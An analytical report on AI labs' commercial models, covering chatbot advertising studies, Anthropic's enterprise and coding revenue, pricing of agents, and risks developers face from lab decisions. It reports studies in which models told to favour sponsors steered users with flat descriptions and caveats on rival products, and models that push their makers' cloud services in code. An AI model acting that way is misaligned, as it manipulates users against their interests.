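Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. Telling the model to persuade nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. The labels reduced that effect by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The models praised the sponsored books, but the techniques most strongly linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. The researchers did not vary these techniques separately, so this link may not be causal.

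Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Those persuaded by a model kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. That suggests most people were content with their choices. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and the experiment can't measure how much people lose when the sponsored product is worse or more expensive.

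*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in situations where a company's interests conflicted with a user's. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, after only a soft instruction to favour it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work on twelve models, with 100 trials of each experiment per model, and obtained a similar central estimate. It also tested four requests that an ordinary user could add. Asking for a comparison table, in a prompt of about thirty tokens, was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendation.

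Both lines of research studied models that were instructed to favour a sponsor. OpenAI says it gives ChatGPT no such instruction. Its ads resemble the placement-only version, which had little effect, except that OpenAI labels them and puts them outside the answer. The results are therefore not evidence that ChatGPT's ads mislead people today, but they do indicate that a company could profit a great deal by moving ads into the answers, and that labels would then do little to protect users.

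There is less research on trust. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. Almost two-thirds found ads in a model's answers unacceptable, and 4.2% found them acceptable. The most common worry was about trust and objectivity. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users seldom dismissed them, but it did not publish the metrics. People may dislike ads in principle but keep using a product that has them, and a low dismissal rate could also mean that users ignore the ads.

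People's reactions also depend on whether they know an ad is there. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues tested a chatbot they had built to work personalized ads into its answers. The 179 participants had trouble spotting the ads and preferred the answers with hidden ones. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared pairs of answers that were identical except for the position of the ad. Disclosing the sponsorship systematically changed which position they preferred. A company that judged its ads only by how much users liked the answers could therefore choose the less honest format.

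Ads can also reach a model through the tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside services that put ads in the results they return to a model. If ChatGPT used such a service to search for hotels, its answer could include a paid recommendation even though OpenAI had not sold the ad. OpenAI's separation between ads and answers would need to cover those results too.

### Signs that ads are shaping answers

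A user can't tell from one conversation whether ads have affected an answer. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that people outside OpenAI cannot inspect its training data or fine-tuning to find out whether it has tilted answers towards a product. They can still look for changes across many answers:

- **Advertisers appear more often.** ChatGPT starts recommending a brand more after the brand begins to buy ads, while similar brands that buy none stay level.
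- **Rivals get worse descriptions.** The answer gives competing products more caveats and fewer details. Salvi and colleagues found these patterns when models promoted sponsored books.
- **The recommendation depends on the format.** ChatGPT suggests an expensive product in ordinary conversation but ranks it lower when the user asks for a table of prices and features.
- **Free answers lead to more purchases.** A question about a broken appliance produces repair advice on Plus and shopping advice on Free.
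- **The principles become weaker.** OpenAI allows ads near health topics, moves them inside answers, or drops its statement about time spent. It has already said that it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.
- **Advertising results enter model training.** OpenAI rewards a model for clicks or sales, or gives the people who train it a revenue target. Outsiders would probably learn of this only from employees, a lawsuit or a prospectus.

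Testing for the first sign requires asking the same question many times. Suppose a researcher asks ChatGPT to recommend a running shoe 200 times before a brand starts advertising and 200 times afterwards, and the brand's share of recommendations rises from 30% to 45%. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, but OpenAI might have updated the model in between, or the brand might have released a better shoe. If all the tiers used the same model and the brand's share rose on Free and Go but not on Plus, advertising would be the more likely explanation.

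Researchers should run such tests in the ChatGPT app. Most earlier work on product recommendations used the API and questions written by researchers, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of consumer assistants. Ads run only on the Free and Go tiers, so an API test could find neutral answers and miss a change that affects most ChatGPT users.

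## Business products: coding agents, usage pricing and enterprise contracts

Ruling out ads in Claude cost Anthropic little because businesses provide most of its revenue. Many of these businesses use agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a website's code. An agent can use far more computing than a conversation. Most of Anthropic's business revenue comes from usage-based pricing, so it rises as customers give agents more work. OpenAI, which has a much larger consumer business, put more of its computing into coding and business products in 2026.

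### Fewer and larger customers

Anthropic's five largest customers together provided about 25% of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to McEachran (2026) in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. That is roughly $8.3 billion, so the average customer in this group provided as much revenue as nine million Claude Pro subscribers, who each pay $180 over nine months at $20 a month.

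Customers of that size can negotiate their contracts, while consumers accept the standard terms. A bank, for example, may want a contract that fixes how long the lab keeps its data, who can read it, and what the lab owes if the service fails. Some businesses also pay a fixed rate to reserve capacity, which guarantees them service when demand is high. InterCapital describes these deals as the part of Anthropic's business with the highest profit margins.

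Sales to a business can also grow without a new contract. Companies measure this with net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic's figure was about 900% at the end of September 2026, according to 华尔街见闻 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, which means a customer that had spent $100,000 would now spend $900,000. The figure leaves out individual Pro and Max subscribers, whose fixed fees can't rise with use. It is high partly because many businesses were spending little in 2025. Customers without long contracts can also cut their spending just as quickly.

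### Anthropic's dependence on coding

Anthropic's prospectus divides revenue by how customers pay.

| Period | Payment by use | Subscriptions | Share from payment by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $0.79 billion | 83% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.06 billion | $3.22 billion | 80% |

Subscriptions include Team and Enterprise plans for organizations, so individuals provide less than a fifth of revenue, and possibly much less.

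Claude Code, an agent that plans, writes, tests and corrects software, has been the main source of growth among Anthropic's products. Anthropic released an early version in February 2025. A year later, Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, or $19 billion at an annual rate, so Claude Code made up roughly 13% of revenue.

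That percentage understates how much Anthropic depends on programmers, because other companies' coding tools also run on Claude. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to 凤凰网, but nobody has confirmed this. Both tools compete with Claude Code and let users choose models from other labs, so they could move a lot of spending away from Anthropic without losing their own customers.

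Anthropic now relies less on any one customer, and none provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 11,900 organizations spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year and 250 pay at least $10 million.

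Anthropic's reliance on coding is harder to reduce. In the third quarter, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who used it spent about $1,500, or 20 times as much. A slowdown in coding would affect both Anthropic's own agent and its sales to rival coding tools at once. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes this as a concentration risk, but also argues that Claude Code is so deeply built into customers' testing and compliance systems that a better model from another company would not easily displace it.

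### OpenAI's shift towards business customers

OpenAI dropped or cut back three consumer plans in March 2026, but only the video app Sora clearly made way for coding and business products. That change makes commercial sense because OpenAI can sell Sora's former computing capacity to companies that pay for each task.

Claude Code had already shown how much companies would pay for a coding agent. OpenAI "rapidly followed" with its own, Codex, according to *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* (Parekh, 2026).

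In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a corporate card company, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's ranking doesn't measure how much those customers spend. In June, O'Brien quoted Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, as saying that OpenAI appeared to be losing its strong early leads with consumers and businesses to Google and Anthropic.

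That month, Altman described OpenAI as moving from research and commercial products into a third phase, with three goals: building an automated AI researcher, accelerating economic growth, and giving everyone a "personal AGI". Coding agents fit the first two. An agent that can write and test a customer's software can do much of the same work for OpenAI's researchers, so the computing OpenAI uses to improve it may help both its customers and its own research. The third goal still requires a mass-market product, and OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's free version and expanded its advertising.

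OpenAI may compete mainly on price in this market. Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in early 2025. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with these published figures in mind. If OpenAI undercut Anthropic by 20%, Anthropic could match the cut and still cover its computing costs, but it would have much less left for staff and other expenses.

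### A $200 subscription and $500 of computing

Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month for a subscription and runs coding agents that cost the provider $500 a month in computing. The provider loses $300 a month on this heavy user, but it earns $150 on a light user who costs it $50. Two light users cover the loss on one heavy user, so the plan breaks even when a third of its subscribers are heavy users.

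Agents make that balance hard to maintain. A person can type only so many questions in a day but can leave several agents working overnight. An unlimited plan also attracts the people who expect to use it most, while light users can save money by moving to a $20 plan.

The table compares four ways to charge these two people. It assumes the provider sets metered prices 25% above its computing cost, so $160 of computing sells for $200.

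| Plan | Heavy user pays | Provider's gain or loss | Light user pays | Provider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a month, no limit | $200 | −$300 | $200 | $150 |
| $200 a month, use stops at $160 of computing | $200 | $40 | $200 | $150 |
| $200 a month with $160 of computing included, metered after that | $625 | $125 | $200 | $150 |
| Metered only | $625 | $125 | $62.50 | $12.50 |

A usage limit turns the loss into a small profit, but the programmer gets less than a third of the computing they wanted. Charging for extra use earns the provider more if the programmer's work is worth $625 a month, which an employer can often judge more easily than an individual can. Charging only for use also suits a company with many occasional users, since it pays little for each of them.

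Users often measure computing at the lab's list prices, which can be much higher than the lab's own costs. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. An agent that reads 20 million tokens and writes 6 million has used $500 of computing at those prices, before any discounts. But Anthropic spent only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on computing for customers' requests in the first half of 2026. At that average, the same work would cost Anthropic about $75, and a $200 subscription would make money.

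Anthropic would still have a reason to limit such a user. It told investors that demand exceeds its available computing, so it may be unable to sell the capacity the subscriber uses to a business for $500. In that case, the limit protects a more profitable sale rather than preventing a loss. Analysts who describe subscriptions as subsidized could mean either that the lab loses money on them or that it gives up a more profitable sale, but only a loss would force it to raise prices.

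Both ways of charging can anger customers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has changed usage limits and may do so again, and that some changes have led to accusations that it misled people about what they were buying. Metered customers can receive unexpectedly large bills. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, so the claim deserves some scepticism, but smaller accidental bills are plausible. A spending cap prevents such bills but can stop an agent halfway through a job.

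### Do safety commitments win regulated customers?

Anthropic presents safety as a reason to buy Claude. It told investors in its prospectus that it trains the model to follow written rules about safety and honesty (summarized in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A bank or hospital might well prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, because its regulator will ask about the systems it uses. But the claim that safety helps sell Claude comes from Anthropic, and there is little evidence from buyers.

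Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 technology decision-makers at US companies in November 2025. It estimated Anthropic's share of company spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023, and its share of spending on coding at 54%. Market share doesn't show why customers bought a product, and the high share in coding suggests that many wanted a model that was good at writing software. A better test of whether a lab's legal form affects purchases would be to ask banks and hospitals which factors decided their last purchase, or to compare labs that offer similar models at similar prices under different legal forms.

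Anthropic has not yet proven that it has a strong position in regulated industries. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who considers large, repeatable deployments in financial services and health care "the next test" for the company. PBC status gives these customers little direct protection, since they can't sue to enforce the directors' duty. A hospital gets much more protection from a contract that specifies who may read patients' records.

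Anthropic's data rules show that safety measures can also put such customers off. Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or Claude's answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping this data for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, the Mythos class, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The rule applied on every platform and overrode the earlier agreements for these models.

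Anthropic had a serious reason for the retention rule, since attackers sometimes steal a business's login details and use its account for fraud or hacking, which is hard to detect without monitoring the account. But a hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no supplier will keep their information. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with the poor reception of several Opus models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Nobody has separated these effects, so the amount of sales lost to the rule is unknown.

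The rule lasted 12 weeks in its original form. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement developed with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, health care and law. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the new system stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while still allowing checks for misuse. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reports that by 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

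The final design may be better for both privacy and safety than the original rule, but the interim arrangement is harder to defend. From September until the replacement was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. By its own argument, this made some kinds of misuse harder to detect. Customers got Anthropic to relax a safety measure within three months, although they hold no votes in the company. The episode suggests that many regulated buyers care more about confidentiality than about a lab's safety monitoring when the two conflict.

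Enforcing usage rules can reduce sales, even outside Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military use. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms. Removing those customers means giving up future revenue on that scale. But some outside experts told Axios that much of this use was probably distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Stopping distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, so it would be weak evidence that the company is making a sacrifice for safety.

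### From model access to applications and consulting

Anthropic first gave businesses access to a model and left them to build their own applications. It now also sells finished applications, and to win large regulated customers it may need people who can integrate those applications with the customers' existing systems. Each step brings the lab closer to the customer's daily work and requires different staff and capital.

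| What the lab sells | What the customer does | What the lab needs | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Builds and maintains the product | Computing, reliable service and few staff per customer | The customer switches to a cheaper model |
| A finished application | Chooses, sets up and supervises it | Product designers, support staff and computing for trials | People try it but don't change how they work |
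| Consulting | Works with the lab's engineers | Many skilled people who understand the industry | Each project is so different that the lab can't reuse the work |

Anthropic says that the Claude Platform gives outside developers the same components it uses to build its own applications. Claude Code was the first big success among these applications. Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates office software, followed in January 2026, and Anthropic says people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat app, so users can move from a question to a longer task in the same conversation.

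Selling applications has taken fewer salespeople than one might expect, because programmers often tried Claude themselves and then persuaded their employers to buy it. For this reason, Anthropic counts the computing it gives free users as a sales and marketing cost. Sales and marketing costs, which also include advertising, staff and fees to cloud partners, reached $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. This way of selling depends on individuals continuing to like the product, so tight limits on cheap plans could eventually harm business sales.

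Anthropic also sells through its cloud partners' marketplaces, which provided 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from about 11% in 2023. This saves Anthropic from having to build relationships with thousands of purchasing departments, but it makes Amazon, Google and Microsoft intermediaries for almost half its business.

Consulting would change the company much more. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. If each consultant billed $300 an hour for 1,800 hours a year, or $540,000, Anthropic would need about 1,850 consultants to bring in $1 billion in revenue. That would increase its workforce by a third and add about 1.5% to its annualized third-quarter revenue. The work makes sense for a lab mainly if it leads to heavy use of the model. A project that loses $2 million is still a good investment if the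 customer then spends $10 million a year on agents. A lab that doesn't want to hire so many people can leave the work to consulting firms, but they may also recommend its competitors.

### Forecasts that a listed company would favour cheaper models

After Anthropic confidentially filed a draft for a stock market listing, the research firm Forrester predicted that public investors would force a choice between profits and progress. Its report *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* forecast that Anthropic would favour cost efficiency over new capability in Claude Code in the near term, and that prices would rise towards the real cost of use.

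One later release fits the first forecast. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5, its newest model at the time, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A $10 task would now cost about $6, so a customer would have to run about two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount. The figure is Anthropic's own, and savings will vary with the work.

Other evidence counts against a trade-off. Anthropic describes its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5.1, as a major increase in intelligence and in the ability to act as agents. Azhar (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that models six months old or less provide over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Investors who want growth therefore have a strong reason to want new models as well as cheaper ones.

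Opus 5.5 also came out before the listing, so it isn't evidence of how shareholders affect Anthropic as a listed company. Competition could explain the lower cost without any pressure from shareholders. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the home appliance company Mill, told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". The evidence for Forrester's forecast would be stronger if, over the next year, Anthropic kept cutting the cost of each task but spent a smaller share of its computing on future models or left longer gaps between its most capable releases.

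## What developers who build on the models should check

A downstream developer sells a product that depends on another company's foundation model, so it has more to lose from that lab's decisions than most business customers do. The lab can cut off access, change its prices or limits, retire the model, launch a competing product, or enforce a contract term that bars the developer from building a product that competes with the lab's. Labs have done all five since 2025, twice with less than a week's notice.

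### Losing access

The coding assistant Windsurf lost most of its direct supply of Claude in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold Windsurf, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also had no direct access to the newer Claude 4 models, while rival tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it at launch. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude Sonnet 4 with their own API key, which required them to open an Anthropic account and pay Anthropic for their usage.

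Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude because of reports that OpenAI was buying the company for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to ..." (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also said that Anthropic had limited computing capacity and wanted to focus on lasting partnerships. Those are ordinary commercial reasons, but Windsurf lost access because of a purchase that OpenAI never completed.

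Cursor, a larger coding tool, faced a similar threat a year later. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Its contract with Cursor gave it "a limited time window to cancel it after a change of control". OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, but refused to supply its next model, Astra, at all.

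Cursor never lost access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs.

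Cursor also had less to lose than Windsurf. Hart (2026) reports in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only 5% of its AI traffic. Truell had a reason to play down the loss, and some customers might have left over that 5%. Still, a product that spreads its work across several labs can survive losing one of them.

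Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, although Cursor's new owner trains the rival Grok models. IDC (2026), a market research firm, considers Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing capacity a plausible reason. Kaplan's objection to supplying a competitor would also have applied to Cursor. Developers predicting how a lab will react to a takeover should therefore look at what the lab needs from the buyer, as well as how it has explained its past decisions.

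### Changes to prices and limits

Until April 2026, the flat monthly fee for a Claude subscription covered use through OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents. Anthropic ended this on 4 April, one day after announcing the change. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but they had to pay for what it used. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs would rise as much as 50-fold. For example, someone whose $20 plan had been covering $1,000 of use at API prices would face that increase.

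Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for outside tools and had to manage its computing capacity carefully, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic Restricts OpenClaw Usage in Claude Amidst Feature Copying Allegations* (2026). That reason is credible, given how much computing agents use. Anthropic offered affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee, The Decoder (2026) reported. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the restriction a betrayal of open-source developers.

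In May, Anthropic said it would let subscriptions cover outside tools again, but only up to a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that from 15 June the credit would be $20, $100 or $200, the same as the monthly price of each plan. A Pro subscriber with $1,000 of use would pay $20 for the plan and $980 for the rest, so the credit did little for the heaviest users.

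People who used Claude Code directly still drew on their ordinary subscription limits, so running the same model through a competing tool could cost them much more. Anthropic may have intended only to save computing power, but the rule also favoured its own product over those of outside toolmakers.

### Model retirement

Labs usually retire a model long after most developers have left it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many labs' models through one API. The median model version was eleven months old when its lab announced its retirement and sixteen months old when the lab stopped serving it. By the announcement, it had only about a fortieth of its peak revenue share.

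Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would retire the model and stopped serving it that October. The decision is understandable, because keeping an old model available takes computing power that a lab could use for newer ones.

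Developers still using a model near its retirement are often the ones who find it hardest to switch. A successor can score higher on every public test and still format an invoice differently or refuse a request the old model accepted. A company that needs a regulator or client to approve each change may need most of the notice period to get approval.

### Competing products and the terms against building them

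Windsurf, Cursor and other companies were already selling coding tools that ran on Claude when Anthropic released Claude Code. A lab has a good reason to release its own tool, since an agent that many programmers want is worth more than access to a model alone. The main difficulty for the older tools is cost. Anthropic spends an average of about 15 cents on computing per dollar of revenue. At that rate, a request that costs another toolmaker $12 costs Anthropic about $1.80 to serve, so Anthropic could sell a similar product for $10 and still cover its computing.

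A lab may also learn from its customers which features people want. ForkLog mentions allegations that Anthropic copied features from OpenClaw before restricting it, though different companies can easily arrive at the same useful feature. A developer should still assume that a lab will notice a popular product built on its model.

Cursor buys models from Anthropic and OpenAI but also competes with their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. It released its own coding model, Composer, in 2025, and in July 2026 it launched Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI business, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). Having its own models makes Cursor less dependent on any supplier, but it also gives suppliers more reason to worry about what Cursor does with their models' answers.

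The labs' terms restrict what developers can build. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid a customer to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", according to a copy captured in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The ban includes training competing AI models and reselling access, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Anthropic uses the same wording in its terms for schools. OpenAI's equivalent rule is narrower and applies only to developing competing AI models.

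Read literally, Anthropic's clause could cover any coding tool that runs on Claude. Anthropic doesn't apply it that way, since companies that make such tools have been among its customers. But a product that doesn't compete with Anthropic's products today might do so after Anthropic's next launch, and its developer would then depend on Anthropic's approval. A developer in that position should ask for the approval in writing.

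Labs have a legitimate reason for these terms, to prevent distillation, but the consequences can reach people who aren't accused of anything. In its notice to Cursor, OpenAI accused Twitter and xAI of breaking contracts and praised Cursor's team, yet the programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor would have borne much of the loss.

### What a price rise does, and what leaving costs

Suppose a developer charges each subscriber $20 a month and pays a lab $12 a month for that subscriber's use. The developer keeps $8, or 40%, to cover salaries and all other costs. If the lab raises its prices by 50%, the developer keeps only $2, or 10%.

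| Change in the lab's prices | Model cost | Developer keeps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 25% | $9 | $11 | 55% |
| No change | $12 | $8 | 40% |
| Rises 25% | $15 | $5 | 25% |
| Rises 50% | $18 | $2 | 10% |
| Rises 67% | $20 | $0 | 0% |

To get back to a 40% margin after the 50% rise, the developer would have to charge $30. It could instead move to another model. If the move costs $300,000 and saves $6 per subscriber each month, a developer with 10,000 subscribers saves $60,000 a month and recovers the cost in five months. A developer with 1,000 subscribers would need more than four years, and would probably have to change models again before then.

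Switching could be worthwhile even if the new model were slightly worse. If a tenth of the 10,000 subscribers left, the remaining 9,000 would bring in $72,000 a month after model costs, compared with $20,000 from staying with the old model. The move would then pay for itself in about six months, or in fifteen if half the subscribers left.

Much of the $300,000 would go on work customers never see. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the usual obstacles to switching models, including agents built into a company's software pipelines, connections to outside tools with their own credentials, and prompts and internal tests written for one model's behavior. It also concludes that large enough savings can overcome these obstacles.

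Some vendors are making it easier to switch to their tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex can import a programmer's saved Claude Code sessions and offers to translate the settings.

The timing of a switch between models also affects its cost. Labs often store the processed text of a long conversation in a cache and charge much less to read it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) sent the same conversations to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and to a Qwen model that didn't. The Qwen model cost about 13 times as much at 10,000 tokens and about 26 times as much at 200,000, but it was about 45% cheaper than the DeepSeek model when neither had a cache. The test covered only two providers, but it suggests that developers can save money by finishing long conversations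 on the old model and starting new ones on the new model.

### How readily developers switch

Developers adopt new models quickly but rarely leave a provider altogether, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper combined usage data from OpenRouter with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In any given month, more than half of the companies used a single model. The share using several doubled from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those companies still sent over 90% of their work to one model. A new Sonnet model from Anthropic mainly drew use from older Sonnet models.

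Zhang and colleagues tracked 358 model versions on OpenRouter every week from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from other labs took about four fifths of the lost share.

The median frontier model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than before, although its market share had collapsed. Market growth explains part of this difference, because revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. Developers were probably giving most of their new work to newer models while leaving much of their existing work on older ones.

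How quickly a frontier model loses its share of use depends on the task. In programming, the share halved in nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. A company that sells a coding tool should therefore expect to change models several times a year, while a translation service may have little reason to.

Both studies rely on unusual customers. A developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line, and the marketplace attracts start-ups that want that freedom. Azure's customers include more established companies, but in the period studied its main closed models came from OpenAI and xAI. Large companies seem to add providers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of enterprises using at least three model families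 rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves over 200,000 employees, so that it could switch between outside models.

#### How prices have moved

A 50% rise in the list price of a closed model would be unusual. Zhang and colleagues found that labs changed these prices in fewer than 5% of the months they observed. When the price of a heavily used model changed, it went up as often as down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash became more expensive after developers adopted them at promotional prices. A lab can also raise a customer's costs without changing its list prices if it changes what a plan covers, as OpenClaw's users discovered.

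Most savings come from moving to newer models. Zhang and colleagues estimated how price varies with capability, speed and other features, and found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores from January 2025 to July 2026 and found a smaller drop of about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. In the same data, the prices of individual models fell by only about 7%.

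Zhu also looked at the cost of a completed task and could not establish that, adjusted for quality, it had fallen. A model with cheaper tokens may use more of them or need more attempts. Developers should therefore be cautious about advertised price cuts, though they will probably pay too much if they never change models.

Open-weight models offer the largest apparent savings. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but closed models still accounted for most use. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's data, found that overall demand responded little to price and suggested that many users will pay more for quality and stability.

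### Whether a charter or the law protects developers

A lab's PBC charter does almost nothing to reduce these risks, because developers can't sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Anthropic was already a PBC when it cut off Windsurf, and OpenAI Group was one when it gave notice to Cursor. Either board could have argued that the decision protected other customers or the company's mission.

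A public mission can give a lab another reason to refuse access. OpenAI told Cursor's users that more capable AI brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. An ordinary corporation could have made the same decision for the same reason, so the charter probably made little difference.

European law gives developers some rights, though few that would have helped here. Constantin points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. The AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give developers documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. This helps developers test a model, but it doesn't oblige the lab to keep selling it.

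Competition law is a possible but difficult route. US law generally lets a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions that mostly concern monopolists. EU law places heavier duties on dominant companies, but the developer would first have to show that the lab was dominant, which would be hard because Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

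Most of a developer's rights come from its contract, and standard contracts offer little protection. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms let the company change prices on thirty days' notice and suspend access without liability if it finds a security or compliance problem. Disputes go to arbitration.

### Reducing the dependence

A developer can protect itself in five ways. The costs below are rough estimates for a small company like the one with 10,000 subscribers.

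| Step | Likely cost | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| List the dependencies | Two or three days of an engineer's time | Any of the lab's decisions; it only shows where they would hurt |
| Test a second model | One or two weeks to build the test, then a day every few months | The second lab making the same decision as the first |
| Negotiate notice periods | Legal fees, and often a promise to spend a minimum amount | A suspension for security reasons |
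| Keep an open-weight fallback | Two to four weeks of work, plus regular tests | Worse results on difficult tasks |
| Watch the provider's announcements | About an hour a week | A decision that takes effect within days |

A developer's list of dependencies should name every model version the product uses, who supplies it, under which contract, and what would stop working without it. It should also cover stored conversations, login details and any feature that relies on users' own subscriptions. Buying Claude through Amazon or Google adds a second supplier but gives limited protection, because cloud companies need the lab's agreement to offer closed models.

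Developers who use a model to write code can end up depending on its maker's services without having chosen them. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether models that write code favor services from their own makers. Some did, and a choice of service in one file often carried over into other files that had no technical need for it. A developer who used Google's Gemini to write a product should therefore check how much of the product relies on Google's cloud.

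**A second model is worth testing on real tasks**, because public benchmarks are a poor substitute. In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared their published results and found that Luna scored higher on 7 of 10 tests of professional and agent work. But on a test of recalling details from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Luna could save money in a coding tool but be unsuitable for a product that searches legal files.

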